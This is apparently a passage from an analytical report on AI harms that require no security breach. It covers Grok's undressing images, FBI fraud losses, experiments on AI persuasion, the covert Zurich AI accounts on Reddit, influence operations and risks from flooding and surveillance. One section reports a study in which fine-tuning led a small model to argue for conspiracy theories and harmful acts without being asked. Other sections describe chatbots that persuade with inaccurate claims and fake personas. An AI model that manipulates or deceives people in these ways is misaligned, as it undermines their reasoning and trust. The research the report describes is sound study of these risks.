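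The terms of service prohibited non-consensual sexual images, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and TechSpot quotes an X spokesperson as saying that the company removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts. These are usage policies rather than access controls. The photographs were public, and X had invited its users to edit them. Many requests broke the rules, and some may have been serious crimes, but none required bypassing an access control.

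X responded on 9 January by limiting the feature to paying subscribers. This was an access control, but subscribers could still ask for the same pictures. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on requests to undress real people.

Better detection would have helped nobody here. The requests were often public, so anyone reading the thread could see that the image was fake.

### What the loss figures can attribute to AI

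The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in its 2025 report, with losses of $893 million. Losses across all complaints reached $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land, so AI-related complaints accounted for about 4% of the losses.

The next table compares losses in AI-related complaints with the totals for the same crimes in an FBI brochure:

| Type of crime | AI-related losses, 2025 | All losses, 2025 | AI-related share |
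|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 1% |

Frauds like Arup's fall under business email compromise. The call to Ana's father would count as a "distress" scam, a type of confidence fraud. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to distress scams.

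The label "AI related" means only that a complaint refers to AI. It misses victims who never realised that a voice or script was artificial, and the FBI says that many victims do not realise this. It could also include cases in which criminals used no AI, such as a fake fund that promised profits from an AI trading program.

Even an accurate label would not measure uplift, because some of these victims would have believed an ordinary caller. The figures also can't show a trend yet, because the report's three-year comparison for victims aged 60 and over has no entries under the label for 2023 or 2024. Business email compromise includes frauds that begin with hacked accounts, so part of the $30 million involved a breach.

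Financial loss is a particularly poor measure of the harm done on X. People filed 763 AI-related complaints of harassment or stalking in 2025 and reported losses totaling $1.4 million, but a woman whose photograph Grok altered to make her appear undressed would probably have no financial loss to report.

### Is AI only making an old fraud cheaper?

Con artists phoned grandparents pretending to be a grandchild in trouble long before anyone could clone a voice. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) dates the first software for making one voice sound like another to about 65 years before today's deepfakes. A sceptic can reasonably say that AI has made imitation cheaper but changed little else.

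Much of the evidence fits this view. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT's phishing emails did as well as human ones but no better, and about 99% of reported losses to business email compromise came from complaints that did not mention AI. A good impressionist could also have made the best-known fake of the 2024 US election, though for more money. Tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs.

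But reducing the effort required matters a great deal when that effort was the main protection, as it was for public facts about Ana. In her threat model, which used invented figures, most of the extra harm came from reaching more families. Grok is the clearest real example. Apps for undressing women in photographs have existed since about 2019, and skilled editors could do it by hand before that. At ten minutes per picture, three million pictures would take one full-time editor about 250 years. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, says in The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* that earlier tools "never had the distribution, ease of use" of this one.

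Some imitations were also barely available before. A fraudster in 2010 could have hired an actor to telephone Arup, but could hardly have filled a video meeting with the faces of the employee's colleagues. Ana's father might have doubted a stranger who claimed to be her friend, and the clone removed that doubt. The sceptic is probably right about written phishing and most of the money lost so far, and wrong about faked meetings and mass-produced sexual images.

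Easy imitation can also hurt people whom nobody has imitated. Once families know that a familiar voice is weak evidence of who is calling, some will refuse genuine calls for help. If Ana later does lose her bag in Lisbon and calls her father, he may hang up on her.

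## How much does AI persuasion change what people believe and do?

Ana's father sent the money because he was wrong about who was calling. A chatbot can also talk someone into something without impersonating anyone or saying anything false. The person may end up better or worse off, so it is harder to tell which of these conversations are harmful.

### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Persuasion includes both a doctor urging a patient to stop smoking and a fraudster talking to a victim. It becomes manipulation when it deceives people or bypasses their reasoning. One rough test for this is whether the attempt would still succeed if the person could see how the persuader was doing it.

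Suppose a chatbot gives a resident a sound argument for a new bypass. Every premise is true, but a construction company has secretly paid for the conversation. People treat a message differently when they know somebody is paying for it. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of a social media influencer whose followers may question a recommendation if they know about the payment, and may otherwise go by the influencer's looks or popularity. The same argument can therefore manipulate one reader and not another, depending on why they accept it. If the resident checked the traffic figures herself and would have agreed even knowing about the sponsor, hiding it was dishonest but did not change her mind. The chatbot did manipulate her if she accepted the figures because it seemed neutral.

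**A true but selective set of facts** is harder to judge. The chatbot tells her that the bypass will shorten journeys and leaves out that it crosses a flood plain. *Believe Me*, a newsletter essay about AI and news, points out that readers can only "frame-check" an article that contains no false facts, which is much harder than fact-checking. But advocates always select their facts, and readers of a campaign leaflet expect them to. The selection becomes deceptive when the speaker lets her think she is getting the whole picture, as when she asks the chatbot for a balanced summary and it still leaves out the flood plain.

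**Flattery over months** can influence someone without any argument. Suppose a companion chatbot praises a lonely man's judgement every evening for months, then praises his plan to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. If he invests because of the praise, it has bypassed his reasoning, and it would probably stop working if he saw how often the chatbot used it. But friends compliment each other too, and no single message looks wrong. The manipulation may be unintended, and only someone who read the whole history could identify it.

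### Why persuasion is the hardest kind to call a threat

Harmful persuasion can be harder to investigate than harms that leave evidence such as a dossier or a cloned voice, because a harmful conversation may look exactly like a helpful one and the person took part willingly.

The best-known example of helpful AI persuasion is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). In it, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that the study had no human comparison, so a well-prepared person might have done as well.

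The facts seem to matter more than who delivers them. In a follow-up with 955 people, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, researchers told some participants that the chatbot was a human expert, and the conversations worked about as well as they did for the other participants. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a 2026 experiment with a newer model, reports that the conversations had this effect "despite" participants knowing that they came from an AI.

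Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also use this method to talk people into conspiracy theories. An analyst therefore can't treat a long, factual, personal conversation as a warning sign. They have to record what the person ended up believing or doing, and then argue that it was false or bad for them. Security teams rarely make such judgements, and many people would not want a government to make them about political opinions.

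### Debates with and without personal data

The experiments at least show how far conversations change people's opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

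GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human who had no data. Leaving out ties, odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). The 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds is wide, from 26% to 161%. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily be chance.

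This experiment does not clearly show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, acknowledged a calculation error. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07), and they now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's persuasiveness to personalisation.

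Other early results were also modest. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in how persuasive language models and people were. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3 to write a single short message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

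### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger experiments have since produced different results. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%.

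Personalisation moved opinions by only an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's values moved opinions less.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would change a person's mind the most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, which is roughly the effect of a version of GPT-4o. A developer's safeguards on its best model would not stop someone from doing this at home with a small one.

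The gains came with lower accuracy. Across all conversations, 81% of checkable claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would move opinions by 15.9 points and get nearly 30% of its claims wrong.

The errors seem to come from making so many claims. Instructing one model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

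### Against champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with competitive debaters and people who persuade for a living. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

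| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

As coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by about four points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was reliably above the AI average.

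The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness.

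Participants were poor at noticing errors, and whether they felt lied to had almost no relationship with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong. This makes it hard to judge whether persuading people with a large number of claims is fair. Offering evidence is a fair way to change someone's mind, but people can't properly weigh 37 claims in 14 minutes. If they treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, the method begins to bypass their reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish this explanation from more innocent ones using their data. For example, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener.

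The human experts were also at some disadvantage because they had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text, while canvassers normally talk to people face to face. The result applies to written conversation, which is how most people use chatbots.

### Voters

Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on the 2024 US presidential election. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 US citizens and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points out of 100.

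The effect was larger among opponents. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by ten points or more, probably because few people had a settled view on it.

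Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in every country tested, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning candidates.

### Signatures and donations

Changing an opinion does not always change what someone does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with an AI about either a real petition or, as a control, a neutral topic. To sign the petition, they had to enter a name and an email address on a separate website. Talking about the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

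The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the techniques, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan when they would act, raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions shifted mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign may therefore need a different chatbot for getting supporters to act than for winning new ones.

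The results for donations were similar. In the last of the experiments with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

No ethical experiment could test whether the same skill would persuade people to empty their savings accounts, which is very different from giving away pennies. But a fraudster does not need a large average effect. If 999 people ignore a chatbot and one sends it £50,000, the average loss is £50, and a survey of opinions would probably detect nothing.

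### How long the effects last

Follow-up surveys give very different answers, partly because the researchers waited for different lengths of time.

| Study | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Confidence in a conspiracy theory, by about 20% | About the same reduction after two months |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Candidate preference, by two to three points | About a third after one month |
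| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on policy, after a chat with GPT-4o | 36% to 42% after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on policy, by 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations, by about 21p | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

Human persuaders' effect on policy views had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was therefore still more persuasive than humans, but by only 1.5 points.

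### What a few points mean

A three-point average shift on a 100-point scale could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way. A vote changes only when somebody crosses the middle of the scale, so the shift does not mean that three voters in a hundred change sides.

Suppose 1,000 voters rate their support for candidate A from 0 to 100, anyone above 50 votes for A, and a conversation moves everybody three points towards A. If the voters are spread evenly, the 30 people between 47 and 50 switch. But real electorates have many committed voters. If 800 of the 1,000 are near 0 or 100 and the other 200 are spread evenly between 20 and 80, only ten people switch.

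Even ten switchers in 1,000 would decide many close elections if every voter had the conversation, because each one takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If only 2% of voters had it, 20 in 100,000 would switch. An advertisement with a quarter of the effect that reached 60% of voters would switch 150. These invented figures illustrate the argument of Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

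Laboratory effects may also shrink outside the laboratory because people can ignore the messages. Participants in these studies were paid to take part, and the conversations with human and AI experts lasted a median of 14 minutes. A voter who gets a political text can delete it. Someone who reads it will also hear from the other side, from friends and from the news.

Distrust can also weaken the effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Knowing that the speaker is an AI seems to matter less. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants shifted their views even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them.

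### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users who had not agreed to take part. They ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

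For some replies, a second model first read the user's posting history and inferred their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. This combined aggregation with persuasion. The method also met the permission and reach tests, because anyone could open an account and read the posts.

The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Replies that used a poster's inferred traits did about as well as generic ones, which is consistent with the small gain from personalisation in the larger experiments. The draft is weak evidence of lasting persuasion because a delta records only what someone chose to say in public that day, and people on this forum have invited strangers to try to change their minds. The study does suggest that AI can persuade people who are free to scroll past its comments.

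The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and users were furious. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers decided not to publish. The invented survivors and counsellors were manipulation by the test of whether persuasion would still work if people could see how it was done, since their authority came from made-up experiences. Users had gone there to argue with people, so their complaint did not depend on whether the arguments were good.

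### Campaigns and covert operations

There is much less evidence from real campaigns than from experiments. The AI-made advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026 were mostly familiar kinds of messages produced in a new way. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found across 4,829 participants that short AI-written messages shift attitudes. But Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. AI makes an advertisement cheaper to produce, but the campaign still has to pay to show it to people.

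Two-way messaging is closer to what worked in the laboratory. According to the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, US campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to hold conversations with voters. The study cites an NPR report and the firm Convos's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. To find out whether such conversations change votes, a campaign would have to withhold them from a random group of voters and compare the results.

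AI companies' reports on covert influence operations describe more failures than successes. In May 2024, OpenAI described five operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm, that had used its models to write posts and comments. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-level scale of impact. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas and used Claude to decide when they should comment on or like other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral.

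Low reach is only partly reassuring. These are only the operations that the companies caught, and a company can see what its model wrote more easily than how it affected readers. The personas in Anthropic's case also seemed designed to last rather than to go viral. Someone who builds trust with a few hundred people would appear to have failed if judged by reach.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

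In all of these cases, somebody told the AI to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would try to persuade without being told to. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 600 claims ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. A simulated user expressed doubt about each claim, and the researchers recorded whether the model argued for it.

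The researchers first tried steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs to push it towards a trait such as flattery or malice. This did not reliably increase persuasion, but further training did. After training on examples of malicious answers, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 70% of cases, up from 23%, and for plainly harmful acts in 82%, up from none.

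The more worrying result came from harmless training data. Chang and colleagues took a set of arguments on uncontroversial topics, removed the deceptive ones and trained the model on the rest. The model then argued for conspiracy theories 59% of the time and for plainly harmful acts 4% of the time. One reply suggested that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary. A company that trained a model to sell products could conceivably cause similar behavior by accident.

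The experiment tested one small model and counted its attempts without measuring whether they changed anyone's mind. Newer and larger models may behave differently. But the finding, like MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, affects who belongs in the actor row of a threat model. Chang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits some systems that have a manipulative effect as well as those built to manipulate, so a developer could not rely entirely on having meant no harm.

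A model can also influence people without arguing for anything. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes an experiment in which models only discussed presidential candidates' policies, and warns that users could adopt the models' built-in biases.

### Will the political effects be large?

*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay that questions the alarm about AI and elections, cites a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. Rand told Scientific American that the 2025 experiments are evidence against the belief that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult.

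Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect fears about AI persuasion to exceed its actual effects. They argue that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They see larger effects elsewhere, such as AI helping groups with few resources to produce material, and states building their preferred narratives into the models they control.

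The two camps mostly agree about the experiments. Tappin, who argues that exposure matters more than persuasiveness, also co-wrote all three studies led by Hackenburg. The camps disagree about whether, and how often, people will have these conversations outside a paid survey.

The sceptics are probably right about campaigns that have to text strangers. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 also suggests that a conversation in spring will have little effect on a vote in November. But the developer of an assistant that people consult every day already has their attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and they can return to the same subject many times. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. If the effects add up, a company could influence opinion through the positions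 its assistant will or won't argue for, even if every campaign had access to equally persuasive AI.

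## Can harms without a breach become catastrophic?

Most of the harms so far affected one person, family or company at a time. The altered photographs on X hurt many more people, but they came from a huge number of separate requests. Some researchers worry that small, permitted acts like these could together cause a disaster for a whole society.

### The scale argument

The argument has three premises:

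1. Each harmful act is cheap.
2. People can repeat a cheap act millions of times.
3. Existing defences assume that such acts are rare.

The conclusion is that the total harm can be very large even though no single event is.

There is good evidence that these acts are cheap, since an AI agent can profile a stranger for a few dollars. But they do not always achieve anything. Koebler (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, describes an email from an AI agent called Kudzu, whose owner had told it to earn money. By its own account, the agent had earned nothing, though its owner had spent $147.17 on computing. Journalists were receiving many such emails at the time, which was annoying but not dangerous.

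Repeating an act also doesn't always repeat its effect. In 2016, the Russian Internet Research Agency ran a large influence operation on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. More posts would probably have reached mostly the same people.

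Many institutions rely on submissions being rare, though few have written that assumption down. Schneier and Sanders point out in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* that older systems relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much people sent in. A magazine could offer to read every story submitted because few people finish one.

If an institution is already near its limit, a small increase in demand can do a lot of damage. Suppose an office can handle 100 requests a day and receives 95. If requests rise by 10%, it receives 104.5 a day, and after a year about 1,640 are waiting. If they rise by 20%, about 5,110 are waiting. Doubling the increase more than triples the queue, even though every request was permitted.

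Even so, a large total is not necessarily a catastrophe. In the earlier illustration, a fraudster with a cloned voice could expect to take €100 from each family he called. Ten million such calls would cost families €1 billion, which a rich country could survive. The damage becomes catastrophic only if it compounds faster than anyone can repair it, for example because people stop trusting phone calls, banks and courts. The scale argument depends on the extra premise that this would happen, which is its most disputed premise.

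### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes it to collapse. The trigger may be modest, because a weakened society might not survive a shock it could once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where seemingly minor emissions accumulate.

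To illustrate the accumulative kind, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. But criminals in this scenario also hack household devices and use them to attack power grids, so the thought experiment does not show that harms without a breach could cause a collapse by themselves.

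Few of the harms below could threaten humanity's survival, so this section defines catastrophe more broadly, as mass death or a lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself.

| Route | What people repeat | Possible catastrophe | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| State surveillance | Profiling one resident | A government that nobody can organise against | Accumulative |
| Simulated opinion | Posting as one invented citizen | Public debate that no longer reflects what people think | Accumulative |
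| Flooding | Submitting one report, comment or claim | Courts and agencies that cannot do their work | Accumulative |
| Knowledge of weapons | Seeking help with one weapon | An attack that kills many people | Decisive |

### Profiling a whole population

Investigating every resident of a country used to take an enormous staff. A government could now profile 50 million adults for about $150 million, assuming a short profile costs about $3, the upper end of what Chen and colleagues reported.

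Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyse vast amounts of public and private data. The campaign group believes these systems can probably map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It infers much of this from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements, because the agencies keep the details secret. But the heads of the CIA and MI6 said in 2024 that their agencies used AI to help "identify key information in a sea of data".

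Only some of this surveillance, such as reading public posts, does harm without a breach. Privacy International cites reports from early 2025 that the US government was using AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, under the name "Catch and Revoke". A student who loses a visa over a public post is seriously harmed, even though nobody broke into an account to read it.

At this scale, a system that wrongly flagged only 1% of 50 million people would put 500,000 under suspicion. A democratic government would presumably see this as a failure, but a repressive one might not mind, since the fear of being flagged also keeps people quiet. Kasirzadeh cites research in which people changed their behaviour because they believed surveillance was everywhere, whether or not anyone was watching.

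This is the most serious of the gradual routes because the damage could be hard to reverse. A government that could identify every organiser before the first meeting would be hard to remove by protest or election. Besides AI profiling, it would need police and courts willing to act on the profiles. There is no good public evidence of how much AI adds to states' existing surveillance powers.

### Simulating public opinion

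Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts work towards shared goals with little human oversight, and they can operate on several platforms. They vary what they write and adapt to people's responses. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to catch because they posted similar messages in similar patterns.

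People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could make a fringe view look like common sense. It could also make crowds worse at judging facts. The average of many people's estimates is often accurate, but only if they make those estimates fairly independently. If each pair of opinions has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average of n opinions is only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

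**Effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand opinions are about as informative as ten independent ones. A swarm could therefore do damage without writing most of the posts, by making everyone's errors slightly correlated.

X's AI accounts now write most of the fact-checks published through Community Notes, a system that was supposed to rely on a crowd of users to write notes and rate each other's. X broke no rules in doing this. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six AI accounts run by X wrote 55% of the notes rated helpful in September 2026. In June, those accounts had drafted about 240,000 notes, of which raters found about 3,600 helpful. Nobody has shown that this did any harm. Human raters still have to approve each note, and the notes may be good.

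There is much less evidence of harm from malicious swarms. Schroeder and colleagues make conditional claims about the damage to democracy, and the fake personas that Anthropic caught in 2025 never went viral. But some harms would not require a large audience. A thousand fake accounts could drive one journalist out of public life. In another tactic, a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

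### Flooding an institution

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for AI-caused surges in the number or complexity of requests that strain a public service. Such surges also happen outside government, and the best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles.

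In 2019, curl set up a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report security flaws. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* and related posts that the programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, largely because people were submitting plausible nonsense written by AI. To find each real flaw, the team now had to read more than 20 reports, up from about seven.

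The Linux news site LWN reports that Stenberg asked people to declare their use of AI, banned offenders and shamed them publicly. None of this stopped the junk, and the bounty ended in January 2026.

Then the reports improved. By April, about 15% or 16% of them again described real vulnerabilities, but reports were arriving at roughly double the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Accurate reports were the harder problem because a responsible team cannot ignore them. In November, the team received one automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scan it had asked Anthropic to run.

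An overloaded team could miss a serious flaw in software that runs on almost everything. If criminals found the flaw first, the result might be catastrophic, but the harm would come through an ordinary breach. As far as anyone knows, this has not happened. In the first half of 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl's most recent high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. Each valid report also leads to a repair, so the large number of reports has made curl safer while exhausting its maintainers.

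Public comment processes are also easy to target. In June 2025, the air-quality agency for much of Southern California voted on fees to discourage gas heaters. It usually received a handful of comments on an agenda item, but more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. The agency had estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech.

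This case comes closest to linking a flood of easily produced messages to large-scale harm, but the link is uncertain. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted roughly 175 senders, and that three of the five who replied said they had not written to it. Five replies are too few to say much about 20,000 messages, and the agency never established that AI wrote them, so the headline goes beyond what the investigation found. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

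Inflating a comment count did not require AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the US government's rulemaking website could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, and the count on one proposal rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Such numbers make headlines, but the law on federal rulemaking does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments, as Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*. For an agency that follows the law closely, the greater danger is that it will miss a useful comment among thousands of empty ones.

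### Assembling published science into a weapon

In the 1960s, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether a country without access to nuclear secrets could design a bomb. In the Nth Country Experiment, it asked three young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design one using only unclassified information. Within about three years they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They did not have to build the bomb or obtain the nuclear material, which is a much greater obstacle.

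US secrecy rules address the same danger, where aggregation reveals state secrets instead of facts about people. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that none of them reveals alone. But the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not stop a chatbot from summarising published journal articles for a customer.

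AI developers already test for biological and chemical risks that don't require a breach. A typical uplift test gives one group ordinary internet access and another group the same access plus an AI model, then compares how well they do on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. Neither group breaks into anything, because the concern is that a customer with permission to use the model could cause mass death.

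This route does not depend on small harms adding up, because one success could be a decisive catastrophe. Repetition matters for a different reason, which is that every attempt is another chance to succeed:

**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)**

Suppose 10,000 people independently try to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If AI raises each person's chance to one in 100,000, the overall chance rises to almost 10%, even though nearly everyone still fails. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

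An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and stealing a controlled material is a physical breach. Suppliers and police therefore have chances to intervene after the attacker has the knowledge. Those chances matter less if an AI system can help the attacker avoid them, so an uplift test that measures only answers to written questions could miss part of the risk.

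### Elections, adaptation and the problem of attribution

Past warnings are a good reason for scepticism. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, and the Forum's report cited AI as a cause. Countries with about half the world's population held elections that year. Deepfakes appeared in several campaigns, but nobody has shown that AI changed a national result. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major votes in 2024.

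Fact-checkers can label only what they notice, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number. Romania's constitutional court did annul the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok, although the published evidence concerned paid influencers and coordinated accounts more than AI. The forecasts of 2024 were also mostly about fake videos, so we can infer little from them about swarms of agents that plan and remember, which were barely possible then.

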